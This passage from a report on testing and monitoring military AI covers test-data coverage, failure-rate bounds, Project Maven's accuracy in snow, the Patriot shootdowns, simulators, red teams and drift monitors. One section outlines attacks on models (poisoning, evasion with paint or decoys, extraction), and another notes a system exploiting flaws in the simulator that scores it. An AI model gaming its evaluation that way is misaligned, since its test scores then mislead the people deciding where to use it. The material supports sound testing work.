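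DOT&E has since sponsored work on the Coverage of Data Explorer, a tool that appears in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). Any such tool has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose features that capture the changes that matter.

### Comparing the test data with a war that has not happened

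The manual's second measure covers whether the dataset contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment, and how closely it represents that environment. This measure is needed because a test set can be very different from the training data and still be useless. Holiday photos, for example, would be new to a model trained on images of launchers in the desert, but they would not make the test more like a war.

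Before a war, testers can calculate only some of the conditions a weapon will face. Weather records show how often snow covers a region in January, and satellite maps show how much of it is forest. But nobody can look up the month in which the fighting will start, the paint and decoys the enemy will use, or how many civilian trucks will still be on the roads. Some conditions also depend on the weapon itself. If the enemy learns that a munition performs badly in snow, it has a reason to move its launchers when snow is falling, and the share of encounters in snow will exceed the frequency of snow in the weather records.

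Choosing representative test data is easier in civil aviation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) defines representative data as data sampled from a distribution prescribed in advance for the system's operating conditions. Engineers can then use standard statistical tests to check how well a dataset fits that distribution. This works because an airline can keep its aircraft out of conditions that the approval does not cover, while a military commander has less choice, especially when defending.

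The Pentagon's planning scenarios take the place of a prescribed distribution. Measuring how well a dataset matches a scenario is worthwhile, but a close match is useful only to the extent that the scenario is realistic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions in which evaluators measured a system are part of any claim about its performance, and that extending the claim to other conditions takes more evidence. A test report on the munition should therefore name the scenario next to the score.

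### What one score can hide

A model's overall score depends on the mix of conditions in the images. Suppose a model classifies 90% of images correctly in clear terrain and 30% in snow. If 5% of the test images show snow, it scores 87% ($0.95\times 90\% + 0.05\times 30\%$). In a theater where 60% of images show snow, it scores 54%.

The mix can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. A competitor that scores 80% in clear terrain and 70% in snow would get 79.5% on the test set, more than seven points behind the first model, but 74% in the snowy theater, 20 points ahead. The two models score the same when snow makes up 20% of the images, so the better choice depends on where the military expects to fight. Buyers can make that choice if they see separate scores for clear terrain and snow, which is a good reason to put both on the model card.

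Testers who have separate scores can also reweight them for a new theater. To estimate performance in a theater with 60% snow from the test set with 5% snow, they count each snow image 12 times and each clear image about 0.4 times. This takes little work, and the estimate is right on average if the snow images in the test resemble those in the theater.

Reweighting also magnifies errors in whatever the test measured poorly. A test set of 1,000 images with 5% snow has only 50 snow images. If the model gets 15 of them right, its true accuracy in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and the estimate for the theater could then be anywhere from about 47% to 62%. With a single snow image, the estimate would be either 36% or 96%, depending on whether the model got that image right. With no snow images, there is nothing to reweight, and the testers have to collect some or admit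 that they don't know how accurate the model is in snow.

Reweighting fails in a less obvious way when a category is too broad. If all fifty pictures labeled "snow" show fresh snow at noon, giving them more weight won't show how the system performs on muddy, half-melted snow at dusk.

### How much a perfect record proves

If a system fails at a rate $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

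$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This calculation gave the earlier figure of 1% for 300 trucks. Three thousand trials without a failure would lower the bound to 0.1%. A single failure among them would raise it from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The trials have to be independent, and neighboring video frames are not. They show nearly the same scene, so a model that gets one right will usually get the next one right too. Thirty drone flights of 100 seconds each, filmed at 30 frames per second, produce 90,000 frames. If the model gets either all the frames in a flight right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 30 independent trials. With no failures, the bound on the failure rate is then about 10%, compared with about 1 in 30,000 for 90,000 independent trials.

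The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose 15 of the 300 trucks stood in snow. A perfect record still gives a bound of about 1% for the whole mix, but nearly 20% for snow alone. To reach 1% separately in each of the nine conditions in the table above, testers would need 2,700 independent trials without a failure, and for all 81 combinations they would need 24,300. More trials in those conditions would not give a bound for a tenth condition that nobody sampled.

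### Project Maven in forest and snow

Project Maven's early models learned mostly from drone video of the Middle East, where American forces were fighting and collecting footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that models good enough for the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different.

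In early 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the U.S. military needed its AI models to find Russian tanks in winter. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software also could not distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off, which made it useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded. The team responsible for the models gathered new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models, after which the scores began to recover.

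Bloomberg figures from 2024 suggest that snow was still a problem for Maven. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks in various kinds of imagery 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy was 30% in snow. The figures don't include false alarms or the number of images. They also don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow, so part of Maven's drop may reflect images that were hard for anyone to read.

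These figures are also old by the standards of AI, and it would be a mistake to quote 30% as Maven's accuracy today. More recent reports describe the system's performance but don't give comparable percentages. According to Bateman and Manson, the military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships in 2023, and by the summer of 2025 its models could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still below what anyone would want, and that on a boat with one camera, a drop of spray could interrupt tracking. Public information may remain limited because, as Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

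The 2024 manual requires unfamiliar samples in the independent test dataset. Testers following it might have found the problem in Ukraine before the war, but only if they had chosen snow and Russian tanks as those samples. For a program built around Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, they could have met the requirement with Philippine jungle, which would not have shown how the system would perform in a Ukrainian winter.

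Maven's labels were also unreliable. Manson said the project first used volunteers from the armed services, who labeled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors 2% of the time, and testers can't confirm an error rate below 1% until someone rechecks the labels.

A label may correctly identify a vehicle without showing whether the people in it are combatants. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 night raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third. The survivor told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his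 account. A test that only measured how well Maven found vehicles would have counted the detection as a success. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### Right a quarter of the time, and 90% confident

In 2021, according to Air Force Times, an experimental Air Force program for recognizing targets failed in a similar way. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the trial in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then had it search for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", although the program's own estimate was 90%.

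An operator who trusted that confidence score would expect 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but get about 75. The score was therefore useless as a warning that conditions differed from those in training. A model calculates its confidence using patterns it learned in training, and that calculation may not work on a different kind of input.

The public account doesn't say how many images the testers used. Testers could also learn little about the cause from this trial, because the sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together. A combinatorial design would have varied them separately, and might have shown whether the program needed pictures from above or examples with several missiles. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing target recognition.

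### Making up for missing conditions

Developers of driverless cars can often fill such gaps by filming more streets, but militaries can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that some data are too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. Testers then have to make better use of the data they have.

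One option is to hide part of the existing data from the model. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this with models that predict movement. It sorts existing scenarios by some characteristic, keeps the unusual ones out of training, and then tests on those. This requires no new data, and because all the data have the same format and quality, only the chosen characteristic changes between training and testing. A military developer could train a copy of a detector without any snow images and see how badly it does in snow. The result would give some idea of how a detector trained on all the images might handle another condition it has never met, although that condition could be harder than snow.

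Testers can also generate the missing images, since the manual permits synthetic data in the independent test dataset. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one AI model to label test images as day or night and checks whether the difference affects the detector. A second AI model then turns day scenes into night scenes while leaving the objects in place. In trials on wildlife photographs and driving scenes, adding the artificial night images made it easier to distinguish models trained on night images from those that were not, and brought the conclusions closer to those from a test set with full coverage.

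That is useful when a test set lacks a condition that somebody has photographed elsewhere. But Hashemi and colleagues had to train their image generator on real night pictures from the same collections. When they instead gave written instructions to a general-purpose image model, the results were too unreliable for testing. They also studied only the change between day and night, which affects the whole scene in a familiar way. A new type of decoy is harder to simulate, because a generator needs examples to copy and an enemy may keep the decoy hidden until the war.

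## Testing the model, the system, its operators and the mission

A good set of test images shows how a model handles images, but not whether a drone's camera will deliver similar ones, whether a tired soldier will believe the result, or whether a brigade will hit its targets using the model. In May 2024, CDAO (2024) published four guides to testing AI that cover the model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operations. The guides are advice, unlike the requirements in Manual 5000.101.

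| Level | What goes in | What testers measure | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained model and labeled data | Accuracy, bias, robustness and resistance to attack | Scores by condition and a record of known weaknesses | Faults in cameras, radio links and use |
| Systems integration | The model installed in its hardware and software | Functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability | Changes in performance after each step of assembly | Misunderstanding by operators |
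| Human-systems integration | The system and typical users | Trust, workload, usability and knowledge of the system's limits | Changes to displays, training and the division of work | The effects of an enemy and of the rest of the force |
| Operational | A unit with a mission and an opponent | Whether the unit succeeds and the system survives | A judgment of what the unit can do, and in which conditions | Rare failures and anything the testers did not stage |

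### One drone at four levels

A small drone might carry a camera and a model that recognizes armored vehicles. The drone sends video to a soldier's tablet with boxes drawn around the vehicles, and the soldier decides whether to call in artillery.

Testers start with the model alone, on an office computer. They might run 5,000 labeled aerial photographs through it and find that it detects 92% of the armored vehicles and draws a false box in one image out of 50. They can also run the old and new versions on the same images to see what the latest retraining broke. In *metamorphic testing*, they change an image in a way that should have a known effect on the model's output. If they mirror a photograph of a tank, the box should move to the other side. This works on unlabeled footage, which helps in regions where labeled images are scarce. However, a model that misses the tank in both images also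 passes.

Next, engineers install the model in the drone. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends adding components a few at a time and testing after each addition, so that faults are easier to trace. Suppose the engineers shrink the model to fit the drone's processor, and video compression blurs distant vehicles. Recall falls from 92% to 81%. The software also records the drone's position half a second late. This doesn't affect recall, but at 20 meters per second it puts each marker 10 meters from the vehicle on the map, so artillery aimed at the marker misses even when the model has boxed the vehicle correctly. Testing the model alone could not reveal this fault, because the model doesn't produce map positions.

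Soldiers then try the system. The drone analyzes five images a second, so one false box per 50 images means six a minute. Even if the software merges repeated boxes, leaving two a minute, a soldier sees 90 false alarms in a 45-minute flight. Suppose the drone also marks 10 real vehicles, and the soldier accepts 9 of them along with 18 of the false alarms. Two thirds of the accepted targets are then wrong. If better training and a clearer display reduce the accepted false alarms to three, only a quarter are wrong, although the model is the same.

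CDAO's guide to this level covers 13 concepts, including whether users can predict what the system will do, know where it stops working, and rely on it no more than its performance warrants. It recommends measuring training on representative troops, because engineers and hand-picked "golden" crews would make the system look easier to use than it is. Testers also need to know how well soldiers perform without the AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* describes a government request for a shared testing system that can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

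In an operational test, a brigade might have to destroy 12 armored vehicles in wooded hills while an opposing force hides them and jams the brigade's radios. If the jamming delays each detection by six minutes and the vehicles move every five, the artillery hits empty ground even though the model and the soldiers do their jobs well. CDAO uses the term "operational testing" for any test in realistic mission conditions, including early trials of a prototype, so testers can discover such a problem before the formal test.

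An exercise on this scale is too small to measure rare mistakes. If the brigade flies 20 independent missions without marking a civilian truck for attack, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 14% of missions, at 95% confidence. Testers also still need the simpler tests, because when a mission involving so many people and systems goes wrong, they may struggle to find the cause.

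### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two accidents in the Iraq War show how a failure can arise from the interaction of a machine, its operators and their surroundings. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. Patriot ran on conventional software, so neither accident involved a learned model.

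According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's picture of the airspace. The crew had trained to recognize generic threats rather than false alarms, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

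Most of these parts could have passed if tested separately. The rules would probably have recognized real anti-radiation missiles, and a well-trained crew would have fired at them correctly. Distribution shift affected the people as well as the machine, because practice at recognizing attacks did little to prepare them for skies full of friendly aircraft.

In the F/A-18 case, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw a false track of a ballistic missile. Their commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, but because the system was in automatic mode, this also let it fire. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether each command worked as designed.

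In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted 41,000 coalition sorties and estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. At a rate of one misidentification per million observations, two million observations would produce two misidentifications on average. To demonstrate a rate that low by testing alone, the Army would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

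Better testing would not have solved every problem. The board noted that training exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system performed poorly, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also found that crews had learned to trust largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

### Five problems for operational testers

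CDAO's operational testing guide lists five problems that AI makes worse: finding the resources for tests, generalizing from a test to the field, working out what causes good or bad performance, dealing with new threats, and tracking drift.

Testing resources are short partly because models are retrained. If developers update the drone's model every month and a field exercise takes three weeks to run and analyze, testers can't repeat the exercise for every version. CDAO suggests automating more tests and concentrating on unusual cases and on conditions that rarely appear in the training data. That is a good way to find faults, but the raw score from a test full of difficult cases underestimates average performance. Testers who also want to estimate average performance have to keep some ordinary cases or reweight the results.

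A model can have difficulty generalizing when its training and test data share a flaw. If every tank in both sets is standing in mud with fresh tracks behind it, the model may learn to recognize the tracks and would still score well on the test. To check for this, testers can film a tank, rake away its tracks and film it again from the same height and angle. If the model no longer draws a box around the tank, the tracks were affecting its detection.

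Testers can also build an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. For the drone, the claim "soldiers can safely use it in woodland" might rest on separate claims about recall under trees, the accuracy of map positions and the soldiers' ability to reject false alarms. The structure makes gaps easier to see, but it can still omit a failure that none of its writers imagined.

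### What the 2025 guidebooks and shared tools add

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems asks testers to join a program while its designers are still choosing requirements. Engineers can't test a requirement that the drone "detect vehicles reliably in all weather", but they can test whether it finds 85% of three named vehicle types from a stated range of heights, in stated weather, with no more than one false alarm in ten minutes. Early tests should also inform plans for using the system. If the drone performs badly under trees, commanders may decide to use it only along roads.

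The guidebook also recommends *formal methods*, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property for every input in a defined set. Engineers might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to two levels can't remove the model's box around a tank in a particular photograph. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of samples, but it covers only changes that engineers can define mathematically, and nobody has a mathematical definition of every way that snow can look.

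The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers machines that act physically by themselves and excludes decision aids. It would cover the drone's recognition software if the drone used the boxes to choose its own route. The guidebook warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from users to designers, developers and testers.

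Several of the guidebook's methods address this shift. Testers can instrument the software's decision process to help distinguish a drone that failed to detect a power line from one that detected it but took a bad route. They can certify a system task by task, so a drone might be approved to follow roads before it is approved to fly through towns. Runtime assurance adds a simpler safeguard that takes control when the main software behaves dangerously. The guidebook also recommends automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries where behavior changes. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a Pentagon-sponsored university research center, likewise argues that testers should try to disprove safety assumptions instead of relying on fixed performance scores.

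Many test teams lack the expertise to do this alone. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a CDAO program, supplies them with shared software. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the program covered only model testing and began with image classification and object detection. One tool looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's answers. Others measure differences between datasets, imitate the effects of a different sensor, launch digital attacks on a model, or turn test results into PowerPoint reports. Another highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, which could lead testers to suspect the muddy tracks.

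Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes a newer toolkit for generative AI, which the company is developing along with its image tools. But software for testing a model can't supply a brigade, a jammer or a typical soldier, and CDAO's own list of problems included a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions. CDAO's testers had also learned from earlier programs that a team's first performance measures will be the wrong ones, and that the team will almost certainly divide its data badly the first time, so it should save some for later.

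### Simulating what a range cannot stage

DOT&E lists safety, security, cost and logistics as limits on live testing. Militaries therefore combine three kinds of test. In a *live* test of a drone, soldiers fly it over real vehicles. In a *virtual* test, they use a real tablet with a simulated drone. In a *constructive* test, a computer simulates everything, including the soldiers and the enemy. Testers can also mix these kinds, for example by sending simulated missile warnings to a crew flying a real aircraft.

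*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence. Constructive tests are the easiest to run in such numbers, but their simulated soldiers do only what programmers expected, so these tests are a poor way to find out whether real soldiers misunderstand the tablet they use.

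Before officials use a simulator's results, they have to *accredit* it, which means deciding that it is good enough for a particular purpose. Engineers first verify and validate the simulator (V&V), partly by comparing its results with live tests. Accreditation for one purpose doesn't carry over to others, because a simulator that reproduces a drone's flight accurately may be useless for testing its camera.

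The largest recent example is the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly a simulated F-35 fighter at a naval air station in Maryland. It could present more modern air defenses, in greater numbers, than any open-air range. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* says pilots used it to fly the final 42% of the mission trials needed to complete the F-35's initial operational test. Pilots flew 64 trials in September 2023. According to ExecutiveBiz, these included defending against cruise missiles and attacking enemy aircraft.

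The simulator took years longer than planned. The Pentagon had hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023), but did not do so until March 2024. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* attributes part of the delay to disputes over software licenses and intellectual property. The Air Force's operational test center, AFOTEC, accredited the simulator for the trials, but DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that it still fell short of its requirements in 65 ways. The program planned to correct these shortfalls before and during later tests.

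The number 65 is a poor measure of the simulator's accuracy, because one wrong radar setting could matter more than dozens of minor faults. A harder problem is that the simulator was most valuable for battles that no test range could stage, so engineers had no live results to compare it with. They could check individual parts, such as a simulated radar, against flight data and rely on physics to model how the parts combine. That approach is reasonable for a radar beam but much less convincing for a learned model.

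A simulator also needs updating whenever the real system changes. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E found that the F-35 program had contracted for only one more delivery of the simulated aircraft's software after a release planned for the following year, and called this unacceptable. Without further updates, pilots in the simulator would be testing an older version of the F-35 than the one units fly.

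### How a simulator adds its own shift

A simulation can mislead testers by including the wrong mix of situations or by representing a situation inaccurately. Let $s$ be a situation, such as a tank under a net. Let $p_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{field}}(s)$ be how often it occurs in the simulation and in the field, and let $e_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and $e_{\text{real}}(s)$ be the model's error rates on simulated and real versions of it. The difference between the field error and the simulated error is

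$$\sum_s \big(p_{\text{field}}(s)-p_{\text{sim}}(s)\big)\,e_{\text{real}}(s) \;+\; \sum_s p_{\text{sim}}(s)\,\big(e_{\text{real}}(s)-e_{\text{sim}}(s)\big).$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of the wrong mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of inaccurate simulation.

Suppose the drone's model misses 5% of real tanks in the open and 30% of those under nets. On a test range where 10% of tanks have nets, it misses 7.5% overall. A crude simulator that ignores nets might produce a miss rate of 7.5% for both kinds of tank. If its operators compare only the averages, the simulator matches the live test exactly. They then put nets on half the simulated tanks to predict the miss rate in a war where half the real tanks have them. The simulator still gives 7.5%, because its nets have no effect, but the real figure is 17.5%.

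Testers can catch this by recreating each live flight in the simulator and checking whether the model misses the same tanks. DOT&E also wants militaries to validate simulations with live data, though testers can do this only for conditions they can stage.

The danger grows when developers train a system in the same simulator that testers use to judge it. The system may learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation, and its test score will then overstate its skill. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from imperfect sensors.

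DARPA and the Air Force then moved the research to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. DARPA reported that the flights revealed no major problems but showed some differences from the simulations. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the early flights tested substantially different software from the later ones.

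In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within about 600 meters of each other at up to 1,900 kilometers per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights showed that AI could fly close-range maneuvers in a real aircraft within safety rules. DARPA did not publish who won. Twenty-one flights were too few to establish a low accident rate, and they could not show how the software would perform against an enemy who was free to break those rules.

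### Testers who play the enemy

In an operational test, troops who play the enemy can respond to a system as a real opponent might. They may notice that a drone always arrives at the same hour, then park their tanks among farm machinery. If they instead follow a script and drive the same road every day, the test mostly shows whether the drone can find tanks on that road. CDAO recommends paying for free play, in which participants do not follow a script, because any of them may behave unexpectedly.

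Specialists can also attack the AI itself. To prepare for data poisoning, they corrupt a copy of the training data and see whether the developer's checks catch the corruption and how much damage it does. Evasion tests use altered images, paint, nets or decoys to cause mistakes. In an extraction attack, an opponent studies a model's responses to copy the model or learn about its training data. A copy of the model makes evasion easier because the opponent can practice on it in private.

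The results depend on how much the attackers know. A team that can only watch the drone from the ground represents an enemy early in a war, while a team with the model's files represents an enemy that has captured a drone and taken it apart. Small drones often crash or get shot down, so testing only the first case would be unwise. Testers also have to try promising attacks outdoors, because a change to a few pixels may fool a model on a computer but stop working when someone paints it on a tank and films it from 800 meters away.

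Any test team is a biased sample of possible opponents. Its members obey safety rules, have a few weeks and a limited budget, and may have taken the same courses as the system's designers. So testers cannot calculate a statistical bound from twenty failed attacks by such a team the way they could from random trials.

Using two teams gives some idea of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses in the drone and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 3 are the same. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. If every weakness were equally easy to find and the teams worked independently, the estimated total would be

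$$\frac{12 \times 10}{3} = 40.$$

The teams have found 19 different weaknesses between them, so about 21 would remain. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to find the same faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A third team from a different background might do more to correct this than giving the first two another month.

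## Monitoring after fielding and the decision to test again

An opponent who fails to fool a drone when it first enters service can keep trying. In 2022, a team of Ukrainian volunteers, who later joined the country's defense ministry, trained models to recognize Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. Then Russian forces left northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads, and the models became much less useful, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This is an example of *drift*, distribution shift that develops after a military fields a system. Tests before fielding cannot measure drift, so US rules require the armed services to monitor fielded systems and retest them when enough has changed.

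### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 makes the service that owns an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon responsible for monitoring it to identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more testing. The fielding review also requires monitoring of data and use. DOT&E sets standards for collecting the monitoring data. The monitoring duty applies regardless of how the military bought the weapon or whether it is on an oversight list.

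After the initial operational test, any change to the weapon must go through appropriate V&V and testing to show that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". The directive emphasizes *operating states*, which describe the system's status. The invented launcher-hunting munition might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. If engineers add a fifth, such as waiting for a second munition, testers have to test how the munition behaves in it. If engineers let the munition go straight from searching to attacking, DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole system.

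Retraining can change a weapon's behavior without changing any of these states. A retrained munition would still search, track, attack and break off, but it might attack a truck that the old version ignored. The general rule on changes covers this case, but the directive does not specify how much testing is appropriate.

Manual 5000.101 also applies to AI-enabled systems that are not weapons, and it covers their effectiveness as well as their safety. The Department of Defense requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. Test strategies must include a monitoring plan. Test organizations must enable timely detection of drift and support control of the fielded system, for example through automatic alerts, shutoffs and the ability to return to an earlier version.

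The manual gives no numerical triggers for retesting, so a program manager could choose vague ones. "Retest if accuracy falls" is useless unless somebody is measuring accuracy. Better triggers for the munition would be a new camera, or a week in which more than 5% of its images show terrain absent from the tests.

Returning to an earlier version helps when an update has made the model worse, but not when the enemy has changed its paint, because the earlier version was not trained on the new paint either.

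### How a drift monitor works

Engineers start with reference data, ideally the images from the tests that the system passed. They then choose a measure of how far recent images differ from the reference. Suppose they sort images by brightness, and the reference set is 20% dark, 60% medium and 20% bright. After a snowfall, the figures are 10%, 40% and 50%. One common measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences:

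$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.10-0.20| + |0.40-0.60| + |0.50-0.20|\big) = 0.30.$$

So 30% of the images would have to change groups for the two sets to match. A practical monitor would compare many features, because snow and pale sand can be equally bright.

To set the threshold, engineers can draw many random batches from the reference data and measure how much they vary by chance. With batches of 200 images and the proportions above, only about 1% would be more than 0.09 away from the full reference set. A threshold of 0.09 would easily detect the snowfall. However, frames from one flight are not independent, so an ordinary flight over a pale field could also set off the alarm. Engineers should therefore set the threshold by comparing whole flights.

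A monitor that checks 100 batches a day with a 1% false alarm rate will produce about one false alarm a day, and people will soon stop investigating its alarms.

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, which may or may not have made the model less accurate. Somebody has to look at the images and decide whether to carry on, restrict the system's use, collect more data, retrain the model or order a new test. The monitor can also miss serious problems, such as the captured tanks in the earlier example or a deceptive pattern that the enemy paints on only a few vehicles.

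A drone that destroys itself is also difficult to monitor because its images survive only if it transmits them before impact. Flights that face the heaviest jamming may therefore contribute the least data.

### Warnings about a single image

A drift monitor that needs 200 images cannot flag a single strange object that a munition is about to dive at. An out-of-distribution detector instead scores each input by how much it differs from the training data, and gives a warning if the score exceeds a threshold. The munition could then break off its attack or request instructions from an operator.

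The detector can miss an unfamiliar input or give a false warning about a familiar one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 5% of the familiar images. It gives 575 warnings, of which 495 are false, and misses 20 unfamiliar images. Engineers could raise the threshold so that it flags only 1% of familiar images, which would reduce false warnings to 99, but the detector might then miss 50 unfamiliar images instead of 20.

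The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error. If a false warning makes the munition break off, the Army loses a flight, but if it makes a ship's defensive gun hold fire, a missile may hit the ship. A warning also helps only if someone has time to act on it, and the Department of Defense requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it.

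The model does not always get unfamiliar images wrong. A detector may recognize a tank on a type of road it has never seen, yet miss one in an ordinary field. Using the model's own confidence as the score is simple but risky, as the overconfident Air Force program showed.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Measuring accuracy directly would avoid much of this guesswork, but it requires knowing the right answers, which people in combat often never learn. A New York Times report from December 2025, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a Ukrainian attack with an AI-guided drone called the Bumblebee. The drone lost contact with its operators, continued its dive and exploded against the outside wall of a building that Russian soldiers were using. The crew could say that the guidance had worked, since the drone hit the building, but whether the attack had harmed anyone remained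 unclear, even though a second drone filmed the impact.

Even a modest check takes a fair number of confirmed answers. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time in testing, and its users want to notice if accuracy falls to 80%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard approximation gives the number of correctly labeled cases they need:

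$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In 69 cases, a model that is still 90% accurate makes about 7 mistakes on average, and one that has fallen to 80% makes about 14. The alarm would go off at 11 or 12 mistakes. Detecting a smaller fall, to 85%, would take about 250 cases.

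A unit that confirms five results a week would need 14 weeks to collect 69. If developers update the model every month, those results will come from several versions, and the unit may never have enough evidence about any one of them.

The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because crews are more likely to learn what they hit when the weather is clear, when a second drone can film the result, or when the target burns. Suppose a model identifies 1,000 vehicles, and people check 200 of the identifications and find that 180 are right. Accuracy is 90% among the checked identifications, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 98% across all 1,000, because the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right. This record would also leave out vehicles that the model failed to detect.

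Militaries can reduce the problem by having analysts label a random sample of all the images, including those in which the model found nothing. They can also park their own vehicles at known positions and fly over them regularly. Both methods take time that a unit at war may not have.

### Retraining and the evidence it leaves behind

When a monitor reveals a problem, engineers have to be able to fix it. The Department of Defense requires tests of rapid reprogramming for every AI-enabled weapon covered by the directive, not only those that go through senior review. For the munition, reprogramming could mean collecting images of a new decoy, labeling them, retraining the model, checking it and loading it onto every munition. A test that timed only the retraining would miss most of the delay.

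Each retrained model is new, so evidence about the old one carries over only in part. In the earlier example, the munition attacked none of 300 civilian trucks, which put its rate of wrongful attacks below about 1% at 95% confidence. Suppose engineers then retrain the model to ignore heated decoys and have time for only 30 new trials with trucks. If the munition again attacks none, those trials alone show only that the rate is below about 10%. Combining the old and new trials would give a tighter limit, but would assume that retraining had changed nothing important.

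Testers can do better by running both models on the same recordings. If the new model makes a mistake, either the old one made the same mistake or the two disagreed, so

$$P(\text{new model errs}) \le P(\text{old model errs}) + P(\text{models disagree}).$$

If the models agree on 3,000 independent recordings of trucks, their disagreement rate is probably below 0.1%. The new model's rate of wrongful attacks is then below about 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Nobody has to label the recordings, which is especially useful when right answers are scarce. But the result applies only to the conditions of the original trials, and it provides no evidence about the decoys, where the engineers wanted the models to disagree.

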